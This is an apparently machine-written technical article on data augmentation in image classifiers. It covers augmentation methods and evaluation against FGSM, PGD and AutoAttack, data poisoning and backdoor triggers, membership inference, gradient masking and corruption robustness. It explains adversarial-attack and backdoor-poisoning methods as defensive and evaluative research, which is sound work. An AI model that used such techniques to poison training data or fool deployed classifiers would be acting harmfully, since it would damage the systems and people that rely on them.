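# Data augmentation as a defence and as an attack surface in machine learning training

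## What data augmentation does, and how models are attacked

Data augmentation randomly transforms, mixes or generates training examples so that a machine learning model learns from more varied data than the original dataset contains. For example, a photograph of a cat still shows a cat after a left-to-right flip, so flipping half of the training photographs produces new examples with little effort. Engineers adopted the technique to raise accuracy on data the model was not trained on. But augmentation also determines which pixels and labels reach the model, so it can weaken some attacks and make others possible.

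Most of the research concerns image classification, and so do the examples in this section. Text has rough counterparts, such as paraphrasing a sentence or swapping a word for a synonym, but these edits are more likely than mirroring an image to change the correct label.

### Training on transformed examples

A classifier is a function $f_\theta$ with adjustable parameters $\theta$. Its training set holds $n$ examples, each an input $x_i$ with a label $y_i$. A loss function $\ell$ measures how far the model's output lies from the label, and ordinary training looks for parameters that make the average loss small:

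$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Augmentation puts $T(x_i)$ in the place of $x_i$, where $T$ is a random transformation, and averages over the possible draws of $T$ as well:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}_{T}\Big[\ell\big(f_\theta(T(x_i)),\, y_i\big)\Big]$$

Training uses random samples instead of computing that expectation exactly. At each step, the training program takes a small group of examples (a batch), draws one $T$ for each, and adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the loss on the transformed inputs. *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation* (Chen, Dobriban and Lee, 2019) explains that the gradient from a single random draw equals, on average, the gradient of the full expectation, so training on transformed batches minimises the second objective.

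Why bother with the second objective? The first one checks the model only at $n$ points, and as Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, observe, a large network can satisfy it by memorising them. The second spreads each point out into a neighbourhood. For a linear model with squared loss, Lin, Kaushik and colleagues (2022), in *The good, the bad and the ugly sides of data augmentation*, write down the difference exactly. If $T$ leaves $x$ unchanged on average, then

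$$\mathbb{E}_T\big[(\theta^\top T(x) - y)^2\big] = (\theta^\top x - y)^2 + \theta^\top \mathrm{Cov}\big(T(x)\big)\,\theta$$

The extra term penalises parameters that make the model's output sensitive to whatever $T$ varies. If $T$ adds independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$ to every coordinate, the term becomes $\sigma^2\lVert\theta\rVert^2$, the ridge regression penalty. No identity this simple holds for deep networks, but the intuition is still useful.

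All of this assumes that $y_i$ is still the right label for $T(x_i)$. A handwritten 6 turned upside down becomes a 9, so its original label is wrong. Chen and colleagues also treat a milder failure, in which the transformed data only roughly follow the distribution of the real data. Averaging over transformations then lowers the variance of what the model learns but adds a bias, so augmentation can help or hurt overall.

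### One batch, from storage to gradient step

CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of 32 by 32 pixel colour pictures in ten classes, has 50,000 training images. The pipeline that DeVries and Taylor (2017), in *Improved Regularization of Convolutional Neural Networks with Cutout*, used on it is typical, and a batch of 128 images goes through it like this:

1. Load. The program reads 128 images from storage. Whoever took, labelled or uploaded the pictures controls what is in them, and for data from the open web the engineer will not know who that was. If a generative model supplies extra images, they usually enter here too, and the people who trained the generator had a hand in them.
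2. Resize. CIFAR-10 pictures already share one size. Photographs from larger collections do not, so library code shrinks or crops them to a common one.
3. Transform. The code adds a border of four blank pixels on every side, cuts a random 32 by 32 window out of the resulting 40 by 40 image, and mirrors it half of the time. With nine horizontal and nine vertical window positions and an optional flip, each picture has 162 possible versions.
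4. Mix. Methods that combine images need a whole batch to work on. Zhang and colleagues pair the batch with a shuffled copy of itself and blend the two, image by image.
5. Train. The model makes its predictions, the program computes the loss and its gradient, and the parameters move one step.

The engineer chooses the settings but often has not written any of the code in steps 2 to 4. Rance, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Augmentation Backdoors*, point out that open-source augmentation code commonly enters training pipelines without anyone reading it, so malicious code could enter the same way.

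An engineer can also run the transformations once, in advance, and train on the saved results. Lin and colleagues distinguish this from augmentation on the fly, which they consider more common and in which the program makes new random draws in every epoch (one full pass over the training set). DeVries and Taylor trained for 200 epochs, so their models were trained on 200 random draws of each picture. With four saved copies of each picture, training would have used each copy 50 times and minimised an average over those four instead of the full expectation. Saved copies have a security advantage because someone can open the folder and inspect them. Images generated on the fly exist in memory for a fraction of a second and can't be inspected afterwards unless the program logs them.

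### The main families

The oldest transformations act on one image at a time. They include flips, crops, small rotations, and shifts in brightness or contrast. Noise augmentation adds a random number to every pixel, so that $T(x) = x + z$, where $z$ is drawn from a Gaussian distribution. Cutout, which DeVries and Taylor proposed, blanks out a square at a random position. On CIFAR-10 they used a square of 16 by 16 pixels and let it extend past the edge of the image, so that most of the object sometimes stayed visible. None of these transformations changes the label.

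Mixup changes the label as well. Zhang and colleagues take two training examples and blend both parts in the same proportion:

$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda) y_j$$

The proportion $\lambda$ is drawn from a $\mathrm{Beta}(\alpha,\alpha)$ distribution. At $\alpha = 1$ every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely, while a small $\alpha$ mostly produces images with very little blending. Suppose $\lambda = 0.7$, the first image shows a cat and the second shows a dog. A pixel with brightness 200 in the cat image and 100 in the dog image becomes $0.7 \times 200 + 0.3 \times 100 = 170$, and the label becomes 0.7 cat and 0.3 dog. A label like this, which spreads probability over several classes, is called a soft label. With the usual cross-entropy, the loss on the blended image is 0.7 times the loss for "cat" plus 0.3 times the loss for "dog".

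CutMix pastes instead of blending. Yun, Han and colleagues (2019), in *CutMix*, cut a rectangle out of image A and fill the hole with the same region of image B:

$$\tilde{x} = M \odot x_A + (1-M)\odot x_B, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_A + (1-\lambda) y_B$$

The mask $M$ is 0 inside the rectangle and 1 outside it, $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel, and $\lambda$ is the share of the area that still belongs to A. A 16 by 16 patch in a 32 by 32 image covers 256 of 1,024 pixels, so the labels are 0.75 for A and 0.25 for B. Some texts, including *A Survey of Mix-based Data Augmentation* (2022), use $\lambda$ for the pasted share instead. Area is only a rough measure of content. The same survey illustrates this with a patch that comes from a dog photograph but contains no dog, so the mixed image is labelled partly as dog although no dog is visible in it.

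RandAugment and AugMix both combine simpler operations. *RandAugment* (Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues, 2019) picks $N$ operations at random from a list of 14 and applies them all at one shared strength $M$, so the engineer has only two numbers to tune. With $N = 2$ there are $14^2 = 196$ possible sequences. *AugMix* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019) sends an image through three random chains of one to three operations each, blends the three results with random weights, and blends that mixture with the original. The original is included because long chains of operations can distort a picture past recognition. AugMix also adds a second loss term that penalises the model for giving different predictions on the original and on two augmented versions. Comparing full AugMix with plain training therefore tests two changes at once, the images and the loss.

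A generative model, such as a generative adversarial network (GAN), learns from the whole training set and then produces new images, so no generated image comes from a single original. *On Data Augmentation and Adversarial Risk* (2020) gives the generator a class label along with random noise, so that every new image has a label. The expression $T(x_i)$ does not quite fit generated images because it applies to a single example, so the paper defines augmentation more broadly, as a random function of the entire training sample.

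### Attacks on inputs at test time

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has changed slightly to make the model get it wrong. The attacker acts after training and controls only the input. A white-box attacker knows the model's parameters and can compute gradients, while a black-box attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs. In both cases, a perturbation budget $\epsilon$ limits the size of the change. A common budget is 8/255 per pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1. This equals eight of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file, a change most people would not notice.

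Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test inputs that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. Ideally, researchers would count the inputs that the model classifies correctly under any permitted change, but checking every permitted change is infeasible for most networks, so they run an attack and count the inputs the model still classifies correctly. The result is an upper bound because the attack can miss changes that cause errors, so a weak attack makes a model look safer than it is.

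The simplest attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014):

$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\, \ell(f_\theta(x), y)\big)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x \ell$ gives the direction in which a small change to each pixel raises the loss. FGSM ignores the size of the gradient and moves every pixel by the full budget in that direction, then clips any values outside the valid range. To force a particular wrong answer $t$, the attacker computes the loss for $t$ instead and moves the pixels in the direction that lowers it.

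One large step can overshoot, because the gradient describes the loss only close to $x$. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps of size $a$ and recomputes the gradient after each:

$$x^{(k+1)} = \Pi_\epsilon\Big(x^{(k)} + a \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\, \ell(f_\theta(x^{(k)}), y)\big)\Big)$$

The projection $\Pi_\epsilon$ pulls the result back inside the budget whenever a step leaves it. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes an early version of this scheme, and later versions usually start from a random point within the budget. The number of steps matters when reading results, since PGD with 10 steps is a weaker test than PGD with 100. PGD also generates the inputs for adversarial training, in which the model learns from adversarial examples computed against it during training.

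Both methods fail if the gradient is uninformative, and a defence can make it uninformative without making the model harder to fool. AutoAttack, a standard answer to this problem, runs a fixed set of four attacks: two variants of PGD that adjust the step size automatically, one that searches for the smallest change that crosses a decision boundary, and one that uses no gradients. An input counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

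Even AutoAttack follows a fixed procedure, whereas an adaptive attacker knows the defence and designs the attack around it. For instance, if a model randomly crops every input before classifying it, an adaptive attacker averages the gradient over many random crops and looks for a change to the input that fools the model on most of them.

### Attacks on the training data

In data poisoning, the attacker acts earlier, by tampering with the training data. The attacker usually knows the task and the kind of data, and perhaps the model's architecture, and controls a small share of the examples but not the training run. Some attacks aim to lower overall accuracy or to get one chosen test image misclassified. Others plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a small pattern in a corner. In the classic method, which Rance and colleagues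 trace to the BadNet attack, the attacker stamps the trigger $\tau$ on some training images and gives them all the same label, for example class 0. The model learns its normal task and also learns that $\tau(x)$ means class 0. To activate the backdoor, the attacker must later present the trigger to the trained model.

A reviewer who sees a cat labelled "aeroplane" may become suspicious. Clean-label attacks avoid that risk because every poisoned example has a label that looks correct.

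Backdoor attacks are evaluated by clean accuracy and attack success rate. Clean accuracy should stay close to that of an unpoisoned model, or the owner will notice. The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the model gives the output the attacker wanted. Rance and colleagues report a similar measure, "trigger accuracy". Even an unpoisoned model's attack success rate can be above zero. If there are ten equally common classes and the attacker's target is class 0, an unpoisoned model assigns about a tenth of triggered images to class 0 because they belong there, unless the evaluator excludes images of that class.

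### Membership inference and differential privacy

In membership inference, the attacker has a particular record, such as a medical scan, and tries to work out whether it was in the training set. The attacker doesn't change the model's behaviour or control any part of training, but can typically see the model's output probabilities for inputs they choose. Many attackers also have similar data they can use to train comparison models. Training lowers the loss on training examples, so in the simplest version the attacker computes the model's loss on the record and guesses "member" if it is below a threshold.

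On a test with equal numbers of members and non-members, random guessing is 50% accurate. Average accuracy can obscure serious leaks, since an attack might do no better than guessing on most records but be almost always right about a few. Researchers therefore also report the true positive rate (the share of members the attack identifies) at a very low false positive rate, such as 0.1%.

Differential privacy bounds what any such attack can achieve. Let $\mathcal{A}$ be a randomised training procedure, and let $D$ and $D'$ be two training sets that differ in a single example. The procedure is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $S$ of possible trained models,

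$$\Pr[\mathcal{A}(D) \in S] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\mathcal{A}(D') \in S] + \delta$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is a privacy parameter, unrelated to the perturbation budget that is also written $\varepsilon$. A smaller privacy parameter means that one example can change the outcome less, and $\delta$ is a small allowance for cases in which the main bound fails.

To apply the definition to membership inference, let $S$ be the set of models that lead the attacker to answer "member". The left side is then the true positive rate and the probability on the right is the false positive rate, so the definition limits how high the first can be for a given value of the second. With $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0.00001$, an attacker who accepts a false positive rate of 0.1% can catch at most about 0.27% of members. With $\varepsilon = 8$, $e^\varepsilon$ is close to 3,000 and the formula allows any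 true positive rate at that false positive rate, although actual attacks may catch far fewer members.

DP-SGD is the usual way to obtain the guarantee for a neural network. At every step, it computes a separate gradient for each example, scales any gradient longer than a fixed limit down to that limit, sums the gradients, and adds Gaussian noise in proportion to the limit. The limit caps the effect of any single example on the sum, and the noise masks the effect that remains.

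## Augmentation without adversarial training

Flips, crops, RandAugment and AugMix need far less compute than adversarial training and usually raise clean accuracy, but on the evidence so far they mostly don't make a classifier resist adversarial examples. In the broadest recent comparison, networks trained with one ordinary augmentation classify only a few per cent of CIFAR-10 test images correctly under PGD. Much higher figures exist, but many come from single-step attacks or from models whose soft labels make the attack fail.

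### Average changes and worst-case changes

Augmentation makes random changes, while an attacker picks the change that does the most damage. The difference is large even for a linear classifier.

Take a classifier that computes a score $w^\top x$ from the 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image (32 by 32 pixels, three colours) and chooses between two classes by the sign of the score. Suppose that all the weights have the same size and that $w$ has length 1, so each weight is $\pm 1/\sqrt{3072}$, or about $\pm 0.018$. An attacker with a budget of $\epsilon = 8/255$ moves every pixel value by the full budget in the direction set by the sign of its weight, and the small effects add up:

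$$\max_{|\delta_k| \le \epsilon} w^\top \delta = \epsilon \sum_k |w_k| = \epsilon\sqrt{3072} \approx 1.74$$

If every pixel value instead changes by the same amount but with a random sign, the effects mostly cancel, and the score typically shifts by only $\epsilon\lVert w\rVert_2 \approx 0.03$. An image with a score of 1 stays close to 1 under this noise but drops to -0.74 under the attack. The attack is strongest when all the weights are equal in size, but even with only 100 non-zero weights of equal size, the worst shift is 0.31, ten times the typical random shift.

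Training on noisy copies hardly addresses this. For squared loss, noise of standard deviation $\epsilon$ adds the ridge penalty $\epsilon^2\lVert w\rVert^2 \approx 0.001$, while the square of the worst-case shift is about 3. Making the two equal would require noise with a standard deviation of 1.74 on pixels that run from 0 to 1, which would obscure the picture. Gaussian noise can support a provable guarantee, but only for a classifier that also votes over many noisy copies of each input at test time. Flips and crops change pixels by much more than 8/255, but the augmentation code draws them without using the model's gradient, so there is no particular reason to expect them to shift the image in the attacker's direction.

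### The theoretical case for mixup

Mixup has a better argument behind it than most. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *How Does Mixup Help With Robustness and Generalization?*, analysed it as a penalty on the model's sensitivity to its input. (This is a different Zhang from the one who introduced mixup.) They use the fact that a blended image is also a perturbed image:

$$\lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j = x_i + (1-\lambda)(x_j - x_i)$$

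The soft label also fits this view, because it splits the loss between the two classes in proportion to their weights in the label. One can therefore treat a blend labelled 0.7 cat and 0.3 dog as a cat picture with probability 0.7 and a dog picture with probability 0.3. Each blend is then a perturbed copy of the image whose label it keeps, and at $\alpha = 1$ it lies on average a third of the way from that image towards the other.

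Expanding the loss to second order around $x_i$ gives the ordinary loss plus terms that depend on the slope and curvature of the model's output near the training images. A small perturbation moves a flatter model less. For logistic regression, Zhang, Deng and colleagues turn this into an inequality:

$$\tilde L_{\text{mix}}(\theta) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \tilde\ell_{\text{adv}}\big(\varepsilon_i\sqrt{d};\, x_i, y_i\big), \qquad \varepsilon_i = c\,\lvert\cos(\theta, x_i)\rvert\;\mathbb{E}[1-\lambda]$$

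The left side is the second-order approximation of the mixup loss. The term $\tilde\ell_{\text{adv}}(r; x_i, y_i)$ on the right approximates, also to second order, the highest loss within distance $r$ of $x_i$. Every training input has $d$ values and length at least $c\sqrt{d}$. The expectation uses the regrouped distribution of $\lambda$, so it is 1/3 at $\alpha = 1$. A perturbation of at most $\varepsilon_i$ per pixel value has length at most $\varepsilon_i\sqrt{d}$, so the inequality also covers the usual per-pixel budget. Lowering the mixup loss therefore lowers an upper bound on the approximate adversarial loss.

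The result requires two classes, logistic loss and a model that already classifies every training example correctly. It extends to fully connected ReLU networks, whose output is piecewise linear, if the gradient of the output replaces $\theta$ in the cosine. It does not guarantee that the upper bound is low.

The engineer also cannot choose the radius, because it depends on the cosine between the gradient and the image. In a toy experiment with 100 random points in ten dimensions, the smallest cosine was about 0.00002 before training and 0.06 after, although several points had values above 0.8. With a cosine of 0.06, $c = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 1$, the protected budget would be 0.01, or about 2.5/255. The budget could be smaller for real images, since two random directions in 3,072 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Zhang, Deng and colleagues claim only that mixup helps against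 small attacks, which they say tend to be single-step attacks, and they leave PGD to future work.

Mixup can greatly improve accuracy under single-step attacks. *Manifold Mixup* (2018), which introduced a variant that blends a network's internal activations, reports that ordinary mixup raised CIFAR-10 accuracy under FGSM from 36.32% to 71.51%. In the same comparison, a network trained on seven-step PGD examples reached 56.10%. Mixup takes little compute, so its 15-point lead over adversarial training suggests that FGSM is too weak a test. The paper's own variant supports this suspicion, since it improved on mixup under FGSM in several tests but brought no significant gain against PGD. *Manifold Mixup* attributes this to blending covering only the directions from one example towards others, while an attacker may use any direction.

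Researchers still commonly use FGSM to evaluate new mixing methods. *S²-FracMix* (2026) compares six mixing methods on a ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network, and uses FGSM error to measure adversarial robustness. The new method has the lowest error, but even under this weak attack it misclassifies 72.52% of the images, compared with 88.24% for CutMix.

### Testing each augmentation on its own

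Most papers that credit an augmentation with robustness also flip and crop the images, which makes it hard to tell what caused the gain. *On Data Augmentation and Adversarial Risk* avoided this problem by training ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10 with one type of augmentation at a time: mixup, GAN images or a "classical" set of flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes. The probability of augmenting each training example ranged from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, with three random seeds per setting. The paper then tested every model against four PGD attacks, which combined 10 or 100 steps with a limit of 0.25 or 0.5 on the perturbation's Euclidean length.

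The classical set gave the lowest test error, 5.39% at its best. Mixup lowered test error by less, and it had the highest error under all four attacks, clearly above the other augmentations. GAN images barely changed test error and left the models less vulnerable than mixup did. So lower test error is not evidence of lower adversarial error. The differences shrank under stronger attacks because every model failed.

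The weaker attack may explain why earlier reports found that mixup helps. *On Data Augmentation and Adversarial Risk* points to another possible reason, which is that the original mixup experiments combined mixup with classical transformations. Eghbal-zadeh, Zellinger and colleagues tested this second explanation in the later journal version, *Rethinking Data Augmentation for Adversarial Robustness* (2024). They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (similar pictures in 100 classes) with mixup, Manifold Mixup, CutMix, Cutout or images from a diffusion model. They tried each method alone and together with rotation, colour changes and flips, at ten probabilities.

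Used alone, mixup, Manifold Mixup and CutMix made the networks clearly more vulnerable than no augmentation, and applying them with higher probability generally increased the vulnerability. Cutout made the networks slightly more vulnerable, and the diffusion images made little difference. All five gave better robustness than no augmentation when combined with the classical transformations. Mixup slightly raised test error, so its effect on ordinary accuracy in the 2020 result did not replicate and may depend on the network or the training settings.

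Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues chose attack budgets just large enough to show differences between the models (1/255 per pixel value, or a Euclidean length of 0.1). At 1/255, an eighth of the common budget, even the best CIFAR-10 models misclassified about half of the test images. The experiments rank the augmentations by robustness, but they give no reason to rely on any of them as a defence.

Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues also repeated the linear example on real networks. For each test image, they sampled random points at a fixed distance and counted how often the prediction changed. On CIFAR-10, it changed for roughly 0.3% to 1% of the points, while PGD raised the error to between 50% and 95%. The two measures rise and fall together across models, so random sampling can rank models, but its absolute values are a poor measure of what an attacker can do.

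Using augmentation, including CutMix, within adversarial training is a separate question. *Data augmentation alone can improve adversarial training* can be a misleading title here, because "alone" means that augmentation is the only addition to adversarial training.

### Soft labels as a confounder

*The Power of Many* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared more augmentations on a larger network, a WideResNet-34-10. These are some of its CIFAR-10 results, given as the percentage of test images classified correctly. Random Erasing, like Cutout, covers part of the image.

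| Augmentation | Clean | FGSM | PGD | FGSM after adding soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.13 | 4.60 | 0.43 | 16.67 |
| Random Erasing | 92.07 | 5.59 | 0.80 | 41.56 |
| RandAugment | 92.60 | 6.37 | 3.72 | 43.48 |
| AugMix | 92.02 | 3.75 | 4.75 | 44.15 |
| CutMix | 90.55 | 23.43 | 4.89 | uses them already |
| Mixup | 90.85 | 21.43 | 6.22 | uses them already |

No method in the table keeps more than 6.22% accuracy under PGD. The AugMix result agrees with *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification* (2025), which states that AugMix on its own is not robust to adversarial examples. AugMix densely samples the neighbourhood of each original image, as *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (2025) observes, but these random samples still miss the worst-case perturbation direction.

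Under FGSM, mixup and CutMix stand out, and they are also the two methods in the table that come with soft labels. Wang and colleagues therefore trained them with ordinary hard labels. Mixup's FGSM score fell to 3.91%, below the score of the network without augmentation. Going the other way, they gave soft labels to RandAugment, and its score went from 6.37% to 43.48%. The labels appear to account for nearly all of mixup's advantage and the blended pixels for very little. (The exact figures need some caution. The ablation lists the same clean and FGSM scores for mixup and CutMix, and they don't match the main comparison, so at least one row is probably a copying error.)

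Much of the gain disappears when the attack takes more than one step. With soft labels, accuracy falls from 43.48% under FGSM to 22.11% under PGD for RandAugment, and from 41.56% to 19.18% for Random Erasing. The PGD results are still well above those without soft labels. Whether the remaining gain is real robustness depends on how soft labels affect the attack.

### Gradient masking

AutoAttack addresses gradient masking, in which a defence makes the gradient uninformative without removing the adversarial examples. PGD then follows an unhelpful direction and fails to find them, and the evaluator counts that failure as robustness.

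Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020) documented a severe case in *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness*. Label smoothing, the simplest kind of soft label, takes a share $\alpha$ of the probability and spreads it evenly over all $K$ classes. They used $\alpha = 0.9$ with ten classes, so the correct class has a target of 0.19 and each of the others 0.09. To match those targets, the network's raw score for the correct class should exceed the other scores by only $\ln(0.19/0.09) \approx 0.75$. With hard labels, training keeps rewarding a larger gap. The measured scores fit this pattern, spanning about -5 to 15 with hard labels and about -0.08 to 0.7 with smoothing.

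Fu and colleagues then attacked both the smoothed network (a WideResNet-34-10 trained on CIFAR-10) and an adversarially trained one at a budget of 8/255. The table gives the percentage of images that each network classified correctly.

| Attack | Label smoothing | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.74 | 86.83 |
| FGSM | 67.17 | 56.88 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 64.01 | 52.32 |
| PGD, 20 smaller steps | 74.83 | 51.24 |
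| Auto-PGD, 100 steps of automatic size | 6.86 | 49.35 |
| PGD from 20 calculated starting points | 0.15 | 49.13 |
| PGD examples made on an undefended network | 8.15 | 85.15 |

Measured by 20-step PGD, label smoothing is the best defence here by more than 20 points, and it takes no extra time and lowers clean accuracy only a little. Under Auto-PGD with calculated starting points, it gives almost no protection. Its accuracy is 6.86%, and the full AutoAttack set, which includes Auto-PGD, could only lower that further. The adversarially trained network loses about two points under the stronger attack.

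The last row is the clearest evidence of masking. Its attack used examples made on a different, undefended model, without the smoothed network's gradients, yet it did far better than PGD aimed directly at the smoothed network. An attacker with full access can always use the same transferred examples, so full access cannot be a disadvantage, and a direct attack that makes it look like one is broken. Accuracy under PGD also rose when the number of steps went from 10 to 20, which is another warning sign.

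It is less clear why smoothing misleads the attack. Compressing the scores cannot fully explain it, because dividing them all by the same number would leave every prediction and decision boundary unchanged. Fu and colleagues found that larger steps and different starting points break the defence. This suggests that ordinary PGD gets stuck near the original image, but they say they did not find the underlying cause.

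Mixup Inference, a defence built on mixup, had a similar problem. It blends each test image with other images before classifying it, to disrupt any adversarial perturbation. *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) broke it on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images with an improved gradient attack that did not account for the defence.

### The Universal Adversarial Augmenter

Wang and colleagues' Universal Adversarial Augmenter (UAA) is a network that turns an image into a perturbation of at most 0.03 per pixel value, close to 8/255. They train it for ten epochs to raise the loss of a classifier that they never train and reset to new random weights at the start of every epoch. This is meant to make the augmenter learn patterns in the data instead of the weaknesses of one model. They then freeze the augmenter and add its perturbations to the final classifier's training images, like any other augmentation.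 This takes less computation than adversarial training because they don't compute adversarial examples against the final classifier while it learns.

The main result is 48.83% accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10, with 92.29% clean accuracy. Training took just under seven hours, compared with nearly eleven for adversarial training, which reached 78.54% clean accuracy. If the 48.83% held up under strong attacks, the result would be remarkable, because the network would be roughly as robust as the adversarially trained one in the previous table while losing much less clean accuracy.

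The figure, however, is for UAA combined with Random Erasing, AugMix and soft labels. UAA reaches 25.06% without the other augmentations, while the rest of the combination reaches 33.58%. Adding UAA therefore gains about 15 points, or about 18 using the 51.17% that the paper gives elsewhere for what seems to be the same combination.

The attacks look unreliable. The adversarially trained baseline scores 48.95% under FGSM and 68.00% under PGD, so the iterated attack was much weaker than the single-step one. This should not happen at equal budgets, because PGD searches the same set of perturbations and can refine them over several steps. Wang and colleagues attribute the high PGD score to the baseline having trained on the same ten-step attack. But Fu and colleagues' adversarially trained network also trained on PGD examples, and PGD was still the stronger attack on it. *Time-Efficient Evaluation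 and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) also reports the usual pattern, in which stronger attacks lower accuracy more. Its adversarially trained networks with AugMix kept 52.76% accuracy under 20-step PGD and 47.91% under AutoAttack.

The baseline is one of several odd results. In the CIFAR-100 comparison, every method scores higher under PGD than under FGSM, including the network with no augmentation (5.98% against 2.81%). On CIFAR-10, a plain ResNet-18 reportedly keeps 20.93% accuracy under PGD, whereas Fu and colleagues measured 0% for a plainly trained WideResNet. Soft labels can't explain results for plain networks. A PGD step size that is too small, different budgets for the two attacks, or a bug in the attack code could explain them. The paper doesn't state its test budget, so a reader can't tell which is responsible.

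One PGD attack failed on 48.83% of the test images, so robust accuracy at the unstated budget is at most that. Another attack in the same comparison, which uses the Carlini-Wagner loss, lowers this upper bound to 46.92%. The true value could be close to 46.92% or close to zero. The PGD result also can't support the comparison with adversarial training, because the baseline's own PGD score is not credible.

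One result in the paper is a possible sign of gradient masking. Against an attack that changes individual pixels without using gradients, the full UAA package keeps 52.91% accuracy and RandAugment with hard labels keeps 53.33%, but under PGD the two models are 45 percentage points apart. The comparison is suggestive at best because the pixel attack, unlike PGD, makes large changes to very few pixels.

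Wang and colleagues report no AutoAttack result, and as of October 2026 no independent group appears to have published one for UAA. Testing the UAA model on PGD examples made on an undefended network would take less compute and still be informative. The same test lowered the label-smoothed network's accuracy from 74.83% to 8.15%.

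## Noise augmentation, image corruptions and certified robustness

Ordinary augmentation does little against an attacker, but it can help a great deal against corruptions, meaning accidental damage such as sensor noise, motion blur, fog or heavy JPEG compression. Nobody picks a corruption to fool a particular model, so the usual measure is average accuracy over many kinds of damage, whereas robust accuracy is accuracy under the worst permitted change. A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. AugMix more than halves a network's error on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, yet the AugMix network in the previous section kept only 4.75% accuracy under PGD. Training on Gaussian noise, unlike other corruptions, also prepares a model for randomised smoothing, the voting method that gives a provable guarantee.

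### How the benchmarks score damage

ImageNet contains about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. ImageNet-C consists of the ImageNet test images altered by 15 kinds of corruption (types of noise, blur, weather and digital damage), each at five levels of severity. Hendrycks and colleagues cite an earlier finding that the error rate of modern classifiers rises from 22% on the ordinary test set to 64% on ImageNet-C. They exclude the 15 corruptions from training to measure how well a model handles corruptions it was not trained on.

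Some corruptions are harder than others, so the score for corruption $c$ divides the model's error by that of AlexNet, a network from 2012:

$$\mathrm{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{c,s}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{c,s}}$$

Here $E_{c,s}$ is the error rate at severity $s$. The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the 15 ratios, expressed as a percentage. If a model misclassifies 60% of foggy images and AlexNet misclassifies 80%, the model's fog score is 75. An mCE of 75 therefore means that the model's error rates average 75% of AlexNet's, not that it misclassifies 75% of images. CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C apply the same corruptions to the smaller datasets, where results are usually plain averages.

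### AugMix

A network trained on one type of blur or noise often learns to handle only that type. AugMix is designed to avoid this by making the training images highly varied. It uses three chains of up to three operations, such as rotation and posterising (reducing the number of brightness levels), each applied at a random strength. Hendrycks and colleagues excluded contrast, colour, brightness, sharpness and Cutout because they overlap with the test corruptions.

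Suppose the three chains give one pixel the values 100, 150 and 200. With random weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the blend is 135. The original image then gets a random weight $m$ between 0 and 1. If $m = 0.4$ and the original pixel was 120, the final value is $0.4 \times 120 + 0.6 \times 135 = 129$. The code makes two such versions of each image, and the network classifies both along with the original.

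The loss then combines ordinary classification with a penalty for disagreement:

$$\ell(p_0, y) + \frac{\lambda}{3}\Big(\mathrm{KL}[p_0\,\|\,M] + \mathrm{KL}[p_1\,\|\,M] + \mathrm{KL}[p_2\,\|\,M]\Big), \qquad M = \frac{p_0+p_1+p_2}{3}$$

The network's class probabilities are $p_0$ for the original and $p_1$ and $p_2$ for the two versions. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another, and $\lambda$ is the penalty's weight. If the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 on the original and 0.8 and 0.4 on the two versions, and assigns the rest to "dog", the average probability of "cat" is 0.7 and the penalty before weighting is about 0.11. The penalty would be zero if all three predictions agreed. The classification loss uses only the original, so the augmented versions affect training only through this penalty.

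On CIFAR-10-C, AugMix cut the error of a WideResNet from 26.9% to 11.2%. On the same network, the error was 22.3% with Mixup, 26.2% with adversarial training and 27.1% with CutMix. Most of AugMix's gain came from variety, since one random chain per image already lowered the error to 17.0%. Blending the chains with the original image lowered it to 13.1%, and adding the consistency penalty removed about two more points. On ImageNet-C, AugMix lowered the mean corruption error of a ResNet-50 from 80.6 to 68.4 and slightly improved clean accuracy. These were the best results of 2019, but newer methods have surpassed them.

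### Stylised and synthetic images

Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025), in *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, combined three ways of varying the training images. They drew about half of the images from a million that a diffusion model had generated. They repainted some of the real and generated images, each in the style of one of 1,000 paintings, using a neural network that keeps the shapes but replaces the textures. They also used TrivialAugment, which applies a randomly chosen operation to an image.

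Generated images have been used for longer in adversarial training than against corruptions. On CIFAR-100-C, they added the least of the three methods tested. TrivialAugment raised accuracy from 48.84% to 65.87%, adding style transfer raised it to 70.10%, and adding generated images raised it to 71.56%. Generated images helped more on TinyImageNet-C, which uses a reduced version of ImageNet, raising accuracy from 44.41% to 48.00%.

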